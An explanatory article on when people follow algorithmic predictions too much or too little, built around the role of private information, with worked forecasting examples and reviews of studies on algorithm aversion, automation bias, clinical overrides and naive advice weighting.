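# When people follow algorithmic predictions too much or too little: the role of private information

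## Private information and algorithmic advice: the background

Algorithmic advice is a prediction or recommendation that a statistical procedure gives to a person, who then makes the final judgement. Examples include a sales forecast for a shop manager, a suggested rating of a scan for a radiologist, and a warning about a student for a university adviser. The algorithm usually predicts better than the person, but the person often knows something about the case that the algorithm does not. How closely the person should follow the advice depends on how much that knowledge would improve the prediction. Early research examined whether people generally trust algorithms too much or too little, and later work examines whether they adjust their reliance from one case to the next.

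Suppose an algorithm gives a shop manager a weekly sales forecast for each product, based on past sales, prices and the time of year. This week it predicts that the shop will sell 100 of a certain water bottle. The manager knows that the bottle is trending online, but the algorithm has no data on online trends.

The trend is *private information*, which means anything with predictive value that the person has and the algorithm does not take into account. Past sales, prices and the time of year are *public information*, which means the inputs the algorithm uses, even if no person ever looks at them. These meanings differ a little from everyday use. The trend is private information even if millions of people have seen the bottle online, because the forecast ignores it. A belief must also help predict sales to count as private information, so the manager's dislike of the bottle's colour counts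 only if customers tend to share it.

The *value of private information* is how much the best possible prediction improves when it uses what the person knows as well as the algorithm's inputs. If the best prediction from the algorithm's inputs and the trend together is 180 bottles, the trend has high value. The algorithm also predicts 100 sales for a kettle, but the manager knows nothing about the kettle that the algorithm lacks, so the best prediction stays at 100.

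An *override* is a final prediction or decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. *Over-adherence* means staying closer to the algorithm than one's private information warrants, and *under-adherence* means departing further from it than that information warrants. One cannot tell from the size of an override which of the two has happened. A manager who raises the bottle forecast from 100 to 140 has over-adhered despite the large override, because the trend warranted 180. If the same manager cuts the kettle forecast from 100 to 80, the override is half as large, but the manager has under-adhered because private information did not warrant so large a cut.

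Both terms refer to what the person knows in that case, which is separate from the algorithm's average accuracy. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies on human health and behaviour in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average. But that comparison is between a person working alone and an algorithm working alone, and the manager can also start from the algorithm's forecast and correct it for the trend. An algorithm that predicts sales better than the manager for nearly every product in the shop can still be 80 bottles short on this one. People appear to use such information in real settings too. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a randomised trial at Georgia State University whose researchers estimated that student advisers had plausibly drawn on context outside the algorithm in about two-thirds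 of their interventions.

### How experiments measure reliance

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant makes a first prediction, receives advice, and then makes a final prediction, often with money riding on its accuracy. The *weight on the algorithm* is the share of the distance from the first prediction to the advice that the participant travels:

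weight = (final prediction − first prediction) / (algorithm's prediction − first prediction)

If the manager first predicts 180 bottles, sees the forecast of 100 and settles on 140, the weight is (140 − 180) / (100 − 180), or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. Some people move away from the advice or overshoot it, and researchers commonly count these cases as 0 and 1, respectively.

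Judging whether a person gave advice the right weight requires a benchmark. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note from earlier work that a weight of about 0.5 generally gives the most accurate predictions when the advice comes from one other person picked at random, yet people typically move only 30–35% of the way toward it. The 0.5 makes sense because there is no particular reason to think either person knows more than the other. Private information removes that symmetry, so the 0.5 benchmark no longer applies.

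Other experiments ask participants to choose whether their own forecasts or the algorithm's will determine their pay, rather than measuring how much weight they give the algorithm's. This design is simple to run and interpret, but it rules out keeping the algorithm's forecast and adjusting it, which is what the manager would most like to do.

### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

*Algorithm aversion* is the reluctance to use an algorithm that predicts better than the available human. In their main task, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to play admissions officer and predict how real MBA students had ranked among their classmates. Some participants first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts next to the true results. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would set their bonus. Those who had seen the model err were less likely to choose it,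 even if they had also seen it outperform them. Choosing their own forecasts cost them money, because the model's forecasts correlated with the outcomes at 0.53 and the participants' at only 0.16.

Dietvorst and colleagues built their model from the same data about each applicant that participants received. Participants had almost no private information, so choosing their own forecasts over the model's was almost certain to be under-adherence. This makes the experiment a clean test of algorithm aversion, but it offers little guidance on what the shop manager should do about the bottle.

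In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast students' test scores. They found that 32% chose to use a model when they could not alter its forecasts, while 76% chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. This may be partly because people tend to think that algorithms weigh information more consistently but humans are better at spotting exceptions to the rule. Private information would matter in such exceptions. But the researchers had told these participants that the model used the same variables they would see, so their wish to intervene evidently did not depend on having extra information.

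Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, *algorithm appreciation*. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The same pattern appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. The team also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they wrongly predicted aversion to the algorithm.

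The two findings are compatible. Participants in the appreciation experiments had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and in the earlier aversion experiments, people who had seen no results also either preferred the model or had no clear preference. The preference for an algorithm also depends on whose estimate is the alternative. When participants chose before any feedback, 88% preferred an algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own.

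Algorithm appreciation does not mean that people rely on algorithms enough. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, the algorithm drew on the guesses of 314 people, far more information than any one participant had. The right weight for its advice was therefore close to 1, but participants gave it 0.34. They gave a single other person's advice less weight, 0.24, but this was closer to the right weight of 0.5.

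The same team tested 70 US national security professionals, whom one might expect to have private information about world events. These experts heavily discounted all advice, and with algorithmic advice they were less accurate than lay participants. This is weak evidence about experts in general, because the accuracy comparison used only three forecasts, and on one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that professionals who discount an algorithm's advice must have information the algorithm lacks.

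Research on aviation had by then found the opposite problem, *automation bias*, which is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. In *Automation*, a report for the US space agency NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students worked through a simulated flight task, half of them with a computerised aid that prompted them to act. The aided students knew that the aid could err and that their gauges were always right. On six of the 100 events, the aid failed to give a needed prompt, and the aided students missed 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 for students without the aid. On another six, the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of the six on average. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the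 gap between the groups as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design.

Skitka calls missing something the aid also misses an omission error, and following a wrong instruction from the aid a commission error. Either can be over-adherence in the sense used here. On those twelve events, the instrument readings were private information because the students could see them and the aid's output did not reflect them.

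Experienced professionals make commission errors as well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. After ten correct suggestions had established the system's credibility, the experimenters deliberately made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong. The figures therefore measure how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a trained reader, but do not estimate how often that happens in a clinic.

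### Why an average cannot settle the matter

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the domain and with how researchers labelled the AI. Another meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), explains the mixed evidence by arguing that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment. A summary by MIT Sloan gives predicting product sales as an example of when people prefer AI, so the shop manager would probably prefer it too.

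These findings show which source people prefer. They don't show whether the preference is correct in a given case, and pooling more studies does not change that. Suppose the manager first predicts 180 bottles and 60 kettles, then moves each prediction halfway to the algorithm's.

| Product | Algorithm's forecast | First prediction | Final prediction | Best prediction | Weight given | Weight warranted |
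|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 100 | 180 | 140 | 180 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Kettle | 100 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 |

The manager gives the algorithm an average weight of 0.5, which is also the average weight warranted. Yet the manager is 40 bottles short through over-adherence and 20 kettles short through under-adherence, errors that don't show up in the averages. Persuading the manager to trust the algorithm more would fix the kettle forecast but make the bottle forecast worse. No constant weight gets both right. This is the problem with giving an algorithm the same weight in every case, a habit that *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* calls naive advice weighting.

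The flight experiment is a real example of an average that hides errors. Students with the aid gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, they got 83.03 right, against 71.85 in the other group, and this gain outweighed the losses on the 12 events where it failed. The overall score is a good argument for installing the aid, but it doesn't show that the students went wrong on more than half of the aid's failures. They followed the aid when their own instruments contradicted it, even though they underrated it on average. Skitka found that they put its reliability at about 81–82%, when it was 94%.

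Improving the algorithm may not stop people from relying on it too much. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* points out that highly accurate automation tends to increase automation bias, which leaves clinicians less able to catch the failures that remain.

The shop manager therefore needs to work out how closely to follow the forecast for this product this week, given how informative the trend is. Someone who supervises many such managers has to find out whether they follow forecasts too much or too little, and for which products, because the two errors need opposite corrections. The supervisor needs to know this before deciding whether to change the data the algorithm uses, what managers know about those data, or who makes the final decision on the order.

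## Working out how closely to follow the algorithm

In the bottle example, the manager knew exactly how much the online trend would add to sales. Private information is usually vaguer. A manager might hear a rumour and form a rough estimate of its effect on sales, which may be badly wrong. The best response is to start from the algorithm's forecast and move it by a fraction of what the information suggests, using a larger fraction when the information is more reliable.

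### The best adjustment

Suppose the algorithm predicts that the shop will sell 200 lunch boxes this week. Actual sales will equal the forecast plus a hidden part, which is everything that affects sales and that the algorithm's inputs do not capture:

sales = algorithm's forecast + hidden part

Assume that the algorithm uses its inputs as well as possible. The hidden part then averages zero over many weeks, because otherwise a fixed correction would improve the forecast. Suppose the variance of the hidden part, the average of its squared value, is 100. The forecast then typically misses by about 10 lunch boxes.

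The manager cannot see the hidden part directly but has a signal of it. A customer has mentioned that a nearby school is closing its canteen, and the manager reckons that this will bring in 40 extra sales:

signal = hidden part + noise

The noise is whatever makes the manager's estimate wrong. For example, the customer may have misread the school's letter, or most of the pupils may already own lunch boxes. Suppose the noise also averages zero, is unrelated to the hidden part and has a variance of 300. The manager's estimates are then typically off by about 17 lunch boxes.

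If the manager adds a fraction k of the signal to the forecast, the error that remains is (1 − k) times the hidden part, minus k times the noise. Because the two are unrelated, the average squared error is:

average squared error = (1 − k)² × 100 + k² × 300

The first term is the cost of ignoring real information, and it falls as k rises towards 1. The second is the cost of letting noise into the forecast, and it grows with k. The total is smallest when:

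k = variance of hidden part / (variance of hidden part + variance of noise)

This fraction is the signal's *reliability*. Here it is 100 / (100 + 300), or 0.25, so a signal of +40 justifies adding 10, and the best forecast is 210. A manager who follows this rule every week cuts the average squared error from 100 to 75. No other rule does better if the hidden part and the noise are both normally distributed. With other distributions, it is still the best rule that adds a fixed share of the signal.

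A manager who takes such signals at face value would forecast 240 this week and have an average squared error of 300, three times the error from ignoring the signals, even though they contain real information. Using a signal at full strength is worse than ignoring it whenever the noise has a larger variance than the hidden part. Milder overreaction can still leave the manager better off than ignoring the signal, which here is true for any k below 0.5, twice the right fraction.

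Now suppose the manager heard about the canteen from the head teacher, who also said how many pupils would need a lunch box. The noise variance might then be only 25. Reliability rises to 100 / 125, or 0.8, so the same signal of +40 warrants an adjustment of +32, and the average squared error falls to 20. The table shows the error from using different shares of each signal.

| Share of the signal used | Error with the customer's remark (noise variance 300) | Error with the head teacher's information (noise variance 25) |
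|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 57.8 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 31.3 |
| 0.8 | 196 | 20 |
| 1 | 300 | 25 |

A manager who treats the head teacher's information as cautiously as the customer's remark gives up about half of the possible gain. Treating the customer's remark like the head teacher's information is worse, because it makes the error nearly twice that of the unadjusted forecast. If the two kinds of signal come up equally often, the best single fraction for both is about 0.38. It leaves an average error of about 62, compared with 47.5 for a manager who tells the sources apart.

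The manager can estimate reliability by writing down each signal before the week begins and later comparing it with the forecast's miss. If the forecast fell short by 10 on average in weeks when a customer's remark had suggested adding 40 to it, the reliability of such remarks is about 0.25. Few shops keep records like this, and a rare kind of information may have no track record. Then the manager has to guess the reliability, and the guess can be wrong in the same way as the signal.

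### What the private information is worth

The same calculation gives the value of private information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that someone could achieve by using it. When the loss is squared error, this equals the reduction in variance. To someone who already has the algorithm's forecast, remarks like the customer's are therefore worth 100 − 75 = 25, and information like the head teacher's is worth 80.

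These values are upper limits on what a person can gain. A manager who uses every customer's remark at full strength loses 200 instead of gaining 25. A person may therefore fail to improve on the algorithm even when the value is high, and may do substantial damage even when it is low.

The value of a signal also depends on what it is combined with. Amin and colleagues prove that what an AI's signal adds to a person's knowledge can be any multiple, from zero upwards, of what the signal is worth alone. The same is true of what a person's information adds to an algorithm. That information adds little if the algorithm already has most of the same evidence (a later section covers this information overlap), but it can also be worth far more in combination than alone.

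Amin and colleagues illustrate this with a rare disease that doctors treat only when they are sufficiently confident of the diagnosis. To use invented numbers, suppose 10% of patients have the disease and treatment makes sense above a probability of 50%. The algorithm's evidence about one patient would by itself raise the probability to 40%, and so would the doctor's separate evidence, so neither is enough alone to justify treatment. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of disease by six, from 1:9 to 6:9. If the two are independent among patients with the disease and among patients without it, together they raise the odds to 36:9, a probability of 80%, which is enough to justify treatment.

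### Adjusting the forecast or averaging two forecasts

A common alternative to adjusting is averaging, in which the person makes a complete forecast of their own and then chooses a forecast between it and the algorithm's. Naive advice weighting is one form of averaging.

Averaging a person's complete forecast with the algorithm's can mislead because the person's forecast combines private information with their own estimate from the public information, which is usually worse than the algorithm's. Suppose the manager wrongly thinks that the shop sells about 150 lunch boxes in an ordinary week, and adds 40 for the canteen to get 190. The algorithm's forecast is 200, so any average of the two lies between 190 and 200. But the best forecast is 210 if the news came from the customer and 232 if it came from the head teacher, so averaging would lower the algorithm's forecast when the news should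 raise it.

The manager's forecast is lower than the algorithm's only because of the mistake about ordinary weeks. The canteen news is a reason to raise the forecast, but nobody could tell that from the 190. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* therefore proposes asking people for an adjustment to the algorithm's forecast instead of a whole forecast. An adjustment keeps what the algorithm predicted from the public information and adds only the effect of the new information.

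The best answer can lie outside the range of the two forecasts even if neither party has made a mistake. In the disease example, the doctor and the algorithm both arrive at 40%, so any weighted average of their forecasts is also 40%. The right answer is 80%, because each has evidence that the other lacks.

Averaging works well when two forecasters have the same evidence but make different mistakes in interpreting it, because some of their mistakes cancel out. The benchmark weight of 0.5 for advice from a randomly chosen person is based on roughly this situation. Averaging does not suit a manager whose main advantage over the algorithm is private information.

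### Deferring to better evidence or better judgement

Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction in work on when to adopt someone else's opinion. Ned Hall distinguishes two kinds of expert in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), a paper on how a person's confidence in an outcome should relate to its objective chance. A *database expert* deserves deference because they have more evidence, while an *analyst expert* deserves it because they are, in Hall's words, "particularly good at evaluating the relevance of one proposition to another".

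The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* sets out, for the case of chance, different rules for following database experts and analyst experts. One adopts a database expert's probability as it stands, but with an analyst expert, one adopts the probability the expert assigns *given one's own evidence*. The two rules give the same result if one's evidence contains nothing that the expert's probability leaves out. Otherwise, the results can differ greatly.

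Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, applies the same idea to human advisers. Elga imagines relying completely on a weather forecaster, who gives a 5% probability of rain without knowing that Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds. It would be a mistake to adopt the 5%, since seeding makes rain much more likely, but it would also be a mistake to ignore the forecaster. Elga should adopt the probability that the forecaster would give after hearing about the seeding. In symbols, if the forecaster's probabilities are P′ and X is everything relevant that Elga knows and the forecaster does not, then:

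Elga's probability of rain = P′(rain | X)

Elga calls an adviser a *guru* when someone treats it this way, and an *expert* when someone adopts its probabilities unchanged. The forecast of 210 lunch boxes follows the guru rule because it is what the algorithm would predict if it could weigh the customer's remark correctly.

Elga could tell the forecaster about the seeding and ask for a new probability, but the manager's program has no input for school canteens. The manager therefore has to judge alone how much the news matters, the task for which an analyst expert would be most useful.

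Even when an algorithm has a good track record, people still need to work out how closely to follow it. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for example, it rains on 5% of the days given a 5% chance of rain. The forecast can still be far too low on the few of those days when someone has seeded the clouds. *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020) defends deferring even to experts who are somewhat miscalibrated, partly because we do not know in which direction they are wrong. Private information weakens that defence because the person who has it knows something about the direction.

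Elga thinks it is rarely right to defer completely, even to an adviser who has all of one's information. If a trusted forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, one should conclude that the forecaster had gone mad. Likewise, a manager who sees a forecast of 20,000 lunch boxes should suspect a data error, even without private information about demand.

Elga's argument about disagreement between equals is also relevant to overrides. Two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch a horse race, and each becomes confident that a different horse won. Elga argues that each should think the other just as likely to be right. If one of them were 70% confident of being right, the disagreement itself would count as evidence that this friend was the better judge, which Elga considers absurd. The argument assumes that neither has extra evidence, so it still allows the manager to adjust for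 the canteen. But it counts against treating every disagreement with the algorithm as a sign that the algorithm has missed something, because a manager who did this would come to feel like the better forecaster without ever checking a sales figure.

Deciding whether to let someone else choose is different from deciding what to believe. According to *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance*, one trusts someone on a question exactly when one expects that person to be more accurate than oneself. The essay *Local Trust* shows that one can trust someone in this sense without adopting their probabilities. In its example, Alice is overconfident when she is 75% sure, but another person still does better by letting her choose than by choosing alone. Likewise, the manager might be right to let the algorithm place the order if the only alternative is to ignore it, but that would not show that 200 is the best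 forecast when the manager is free to change it.

### The broken-leg dispute

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a justified override. Suppose a statistical formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would then disregard the prediction. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl argued that formulas generally predict at least as well as clinicians, and he used the broken leg as an example of an exception.

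A broken leg is unusually good private information. It is easy to verify and leaves little doubt about whether the person will go out that evening, so its noise variance is close to zero and its reliability is close to 1. The dispute is over how often the reasons people give for overriding an algorithm are nearly this reliable.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl concluded in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout later developed the argument in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005). They argue that people who follow a rule except when a case looks special, which they call "selective defection", are usually less accurate than if they had always followed the rule. Almost every case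 has something unusual about it, so a person looking for a reason to override can nearly always find one.

Dawes and colleagues cite a study by Leli and Filskov on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A statistical rule correctly identified 83% of new cases. Clinicians who worked from the same data without the rule identified 63% if they were inexperienced and 58% if they were experienced. Other clinicians, who also received the rule's results, identified 68% if they were inexperienced and 75% if they were experienced. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had always followed the rule.

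This is good evidence that people override too often when they have nothing to add. It is much weaker evidence about private information, because the clinicians and the rule used the same test results, so the clinicians had hardly any chance to spot a broken leg that the rule missed. Dawes and colleagues partly answered this objection. They reported that clinicians generally failed to beat statistical methods even when they had more information, and that the extra information often did nothing to close the gap. This can happen because, as in the lunch-box example, someone who takes a noisy signal at face value can do worse than someone who never received it.

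Those who defend overrides reply that experts often have relevant information that the algorithm lacks. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) use human judgement to tell apart cases that an algorithm cannot distinguish. If two patients have identical records, an algorithm that uses only the records must give them the same prediction. A doctor who has met both may notice that one is much sicker. This approach does not require the doctor to be better than the algorithm overall, or even good at reading records.

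*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) provides field evidence from the Georgia State University advising programme, where five advisers logged what they did in 5,269 meetings with students. The researchers tested whether the advisers' actions were related to students' later results after accounting for the data available to an algorithm, and found that five kinds of action were. From this, they estimated that about two in three interventions plausibly drew on context outside that data. The advisers' notes, which mentioned money problems, career goals and personal circumstances, were consistent with this. But the researchers stress that passing their test is necessary for expertise and does not prove it. An adviser's action might also affect a student's results directly, which makes its link to those results harder to interpret than a forecast's. And even if the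 advisers had useful private information, they may not have given it the right weight.

The two sides are therefore mostly answering different questions. The defenders show that broken legs exist, while the critics show that people also see them where there are none. The right policy depends on how noisy people's reasons are and how strongly people act on them. If people use every signal at full strength, banning overrides improves accuracy when the noise has a larger variance than the hidden part, and reduces accuracy when the variance is smaller. A ban would cut the manager's error from 300 to 100 when the signal is customers' remarks, but raise it from 25 to 100 when the signal is information from the head teacher. Dawes and colleagues themselves suggested that clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding less often, though they said that nobody had studied this adequately.

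### Measuring reliance across many cases

Researchers usually measure how closely people follow an algorithm by the weight they put on it. This weight is how far a person moves their first prediction toward the algorithm's, as a share of the initial distance between the two. The measure has some serious flaws when people have private information.

One flaw comes from counting weights above 1 as 1 and weights below 0 as 0. Suppose the manager first predicts 190 lunch boxes, sees the forecast of 200, realises that 150 was too low for an ordinary week, and correctly settles on 210. The weight is (210 − 190) / (200 − 190), or 2, which the researcher records as 1. A manager who copied the forecast would also get a 1, so the researcher couldn't distinguish perfect use of private information from no use of it.

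The weight is also unstable when the two predictions are close together. If the manager first predicts 199 and the algorithm predicts 200, a final prediction of 201 gives a weight of 2 and a final prediction of 198 gives −1. If the manager first predicts 100 instead, changing the final prediction by one lunch box moves the weight by only 0.01. When the two predictions are identical, the weight is undefined. Researchers can drop such cases, but that excludes cases like the disease example, in which two matching predictions of 40% should lead to a final answer of 80%.

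Finally, the same error in the weight can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. Giving the algorithm a weight that is 0.5 too high or too low adds 25 to the expected squared error when the predictions are 10 apart, and 2,500 when they are 100 apart. An average weight counts both errors equally.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid these problems by measuring errors by the losses they cause. Their method applies to choices between a person's own recommendation and an AI's. They define the *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which the decision-maker follows the AI. They exclude cases of agreement because following either recommendation then leads to the same choice.

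They object to a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting the AI's recommendation when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because nobody knows at the time whether it is right. Someone who accepts a recommendation with a 90% chance of being right has decided well even if it turns out wrong. The definition also leads to contradictory diagnoses. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. But in several studies with this result, most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, which the definition counts as relying too much.

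Guo and colleagues instead compare people's actual score with three others:

- The *baseline* is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- The *benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, and always picks the one with the better expected result.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score that an ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real people did.

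The *reliance loss* is the gap between the benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The *discrimination loss* is the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the actual score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, so a loss of 1 equals the full possible gain from combining the two sources well.

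Suppose a manager and an algorithm disagree about whether to reorder 100 products. The algorithm is right about 70 and the manager's first opinion is right about 30, and an ideal decision-maker could tell which were which. The benchmark is 100 correct decisions and the baseline is 70. The manager follows the algorithm on 80 products, 60 where it is right and 20 where it is wrong, and so makes 70 correct decisions. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the algorithm 80 times would get 90 right. The reliance loss is (100 − 90) / 30, or one third, and the discrimination loss is (90 − 70) / 30, or two thirds.

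The manager in this example follows the algorithm too often, but persuading them to follow it 70 times instead of 80 would leave most of the problem unsolved. If they chose the 70 products badly, it might not help at all. The bottle and kettle from the previous section are a more extreme case, since the manager's average weight was exactly right and both forecasts were wrong.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explaining the AI's answers had not improved performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little.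 Most of the shortfall came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. This suggests that an explanation should help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail, instead of making them generally more or less trusting.

In another of the reanalysed experiments, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from having their opinions as well. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people know when to depart from an AI, because they rarely had a good reason to.

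In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's straight away. Making a prediction first brought people's overall reliance closer to the ideal level, but their discrimination loss was slightly higher. An intervention can therefore improve how often people follow an algorithm without helping them decide when to follow it.

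The method has two limits when people have private information. It covers only a choice between two recommendations, so it cannot represent a manager who sees forecasts of 190 and 200 and answers 210. It also assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows only what the researchers recorded. If the manager hears about the canteen after giving a first opinion, the benchmark omits that information and understates what a good decision-maker could achieve.

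The benchmark can also be too high when nearly every case in an experiment is unique. A calculation that matches each case to its known outcome then gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight, which inflates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues used this calculation for their main results, then repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions. They also point out that discrimination loss can arise because people misjudge when the AI is likely to be right or because they misjudge when they themselves are. A manager who trusts the customer as much as the head teacher is misjudging their own information, and learning more about the algorithm's accuracy would not correct that.

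## Checking whether every case gets the same weight

People may follow an algorithm in the wrong cases because they give it the same weight whatever they know about each case, a habit called naive advice weighting. Maya Balakrishnan, Kris Ferreira and Jordan Tong proposed and tested this idea in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, a 2022 working paper published in *Management Science* in 2026.

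### One habit, two opposite errors

Let w be the weight a person puts on the algorithm's prediction. Someone who uses naive advice weighting keeps w the same in every case, while someone who uses case-by-case weighting lowers w when their private information is more valuable.

The demand equation from the experiment shows how a constant weight goes wrong. Participants predicted the demand for products, which depended on two numbers, A and B:

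demand = 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B

The algorithm used only A, so B was private information. For any product with A = 50, the algorithm predicts 131 + 80 = 211. If B = 100, true demand is 286, and the prediction is 75 too low. If B = 4, true demand is 214, and the prediction is only 3 too low.

A participant might first guess 250 and 190, then move each guess a third of the way to the algorithm's prediction, ending at 237 and 197. For the first product, the participant has over-adhered by going only 26 above the algorithm's prediction when B warranted going 75 above it. For the second, the participant has under-adhered by going 14 below the algorithm's prediction when B warranted going 3 above it.

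| What the participant does | Prediction when B = 100 (truth 286) | Error | Prediction when B = 4 (truth 214) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first guess (w = 0) | 250 | 36 | 190 | 24 |
| Moves a third of the way both times | 237 | 49 | 197 | 17 |
| Copies the algorithm both times (w = 1) | 211 | 75 | 211 | 3 |
| Chooses the better of w = 0 and w = 1 each time | 250 | 36 | 211 | 3 |
| Adds the effect of B to the algorithm's prediction | 286 | 0 | 214 | 0 |

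As with the bottle and the kettle, no constant weight suits both products. Choosing a separate weight for each product helps but still leaves an error of 36 on the first, because no average of 250 and 211 can reach 286. Similarly, no average of 190 and 211 can reach 214.

The best answer often lies outside the interval between the person's first guess and the algorithm's prediction. Suppose the first guess includes the full effect of the person's private information, plus some mistake in reading the public information. The best answer then lies inside the interval only if the mistake exaggerates the effect of the private information. If mistakes are equally likely in either direction, the best answer lies outside the interval half the time. It lies outside more often if people are too timid to build the full effect of their private information into their first guess.

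### What a constant weight costs

The two products are only an illustration, but a little algebra gives the general result. Split the first prediction into three parts:

first prediction = algorithm's prediction + effect of private information + own mistake

For simplicity, assume that the person knows the effect of the private information exactly. The best prediction is then the algorithm's prediction plus that effect. After averaging with weight w, the error that remains is (1 − w) times the person's own mistake, minus w times the effect. If the mistakes average zero and have nothing to do with the effect, the average squared error is:

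average squared error = (1 − w)² × M + w² × V

Here M is the average squared mistake and V is the average squared effect, which is also the value of the private information. A larger w removes more of the person's mistakes but also more of what the person knows. The error is smallest when:

w = M / (M + V)

The best weight on the algorithm's prediction is 1 when private information has no value, and it falls towards 0 as that value grows. When private information is valuable in some cases and not in others, the best constant weight lies between the best weights for the two kinds of case. Someone who uses it will therefore over-adhere when private information is valuable and under-adhere when it is not. If private information has the same value in every case, the same weight is best for all of them.

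For example, suppose a participant's own mistakes are typically about 30 units, so M is 900. B moves demand up or down by 3 units for half the products, so V is 9, and by 75 units for the other half, so V is 5,625. The best weight is 0.99 for the first half and 0.14 for the second. The best constant weight across all products is 0.24.

| Rule | Typical error when B matters little | Typical error when B matters a lot |
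|---|---|---|
| Constant weight of 0.24 | 22.7 | 29.1 |
| Constant weight of 0.8 | 6.5 | 60.3 |
| Best weight for each kind of product | 3.0 | 27.9 |
| Adding the effect of B to the algorithm's prediction | 0 | 0 |

If a participant always gives the algorithm a weight of 0.24, nearly all the harm occurs on ordinary products, where the participant should have copied the algorithm. If the weight is always 0.8, most of the harm occurs on products where the participant knew something important. Using a constant weight can therefore look like stubbornness in a workplace where people trust the algorithm little, and like blind obedience where they trust it a lot.

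### The experiment

In their first study, Balakrishnan and colleagues recruited 359 people online and asked them to predict demand for 20 products with the algorithm's predictions available. They divided participants into three groups. Private information was worth little for every product in the first group and a lot for every product in the second, while the third group had a mix of both kinds of product.

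The comparison groups each saw only one kind of product, so their participants could do well by treating all 20 products the same way, such as by always staying close to the algorithm. Participants in the mixed group had to vary how much weight they gave the algorithm from one product to the next.

In the mixed group, people gave the algorithm nearly the same weight, on average, for both kinds of product. The researchers estimated that this bias increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

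The near-equal weights are more direct evidence than the increase in error, which depends on treating the other two groups as a stand-in for good weighting. Those groups' weights may not have been ideal. If so, the percentages understate how far the mixed group was from the best possible predictions. But a mixture is also harder to deal with than 20 products of one kind. Participants who had to keep checking which kind of product was on the screen might have made more mistakes for reasons other than the weights, and those mistakes would inflate the estimate.

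Average weights can also hide differences between people. Suppose that half the participants sensibly lowered their weight when B was important, and the other half raised it because they found large values of B confusing. The two averages would match even though nobody had used a constant weight. Testing whether people use a constant weight therefore requires comparing each person's own weights across cases.

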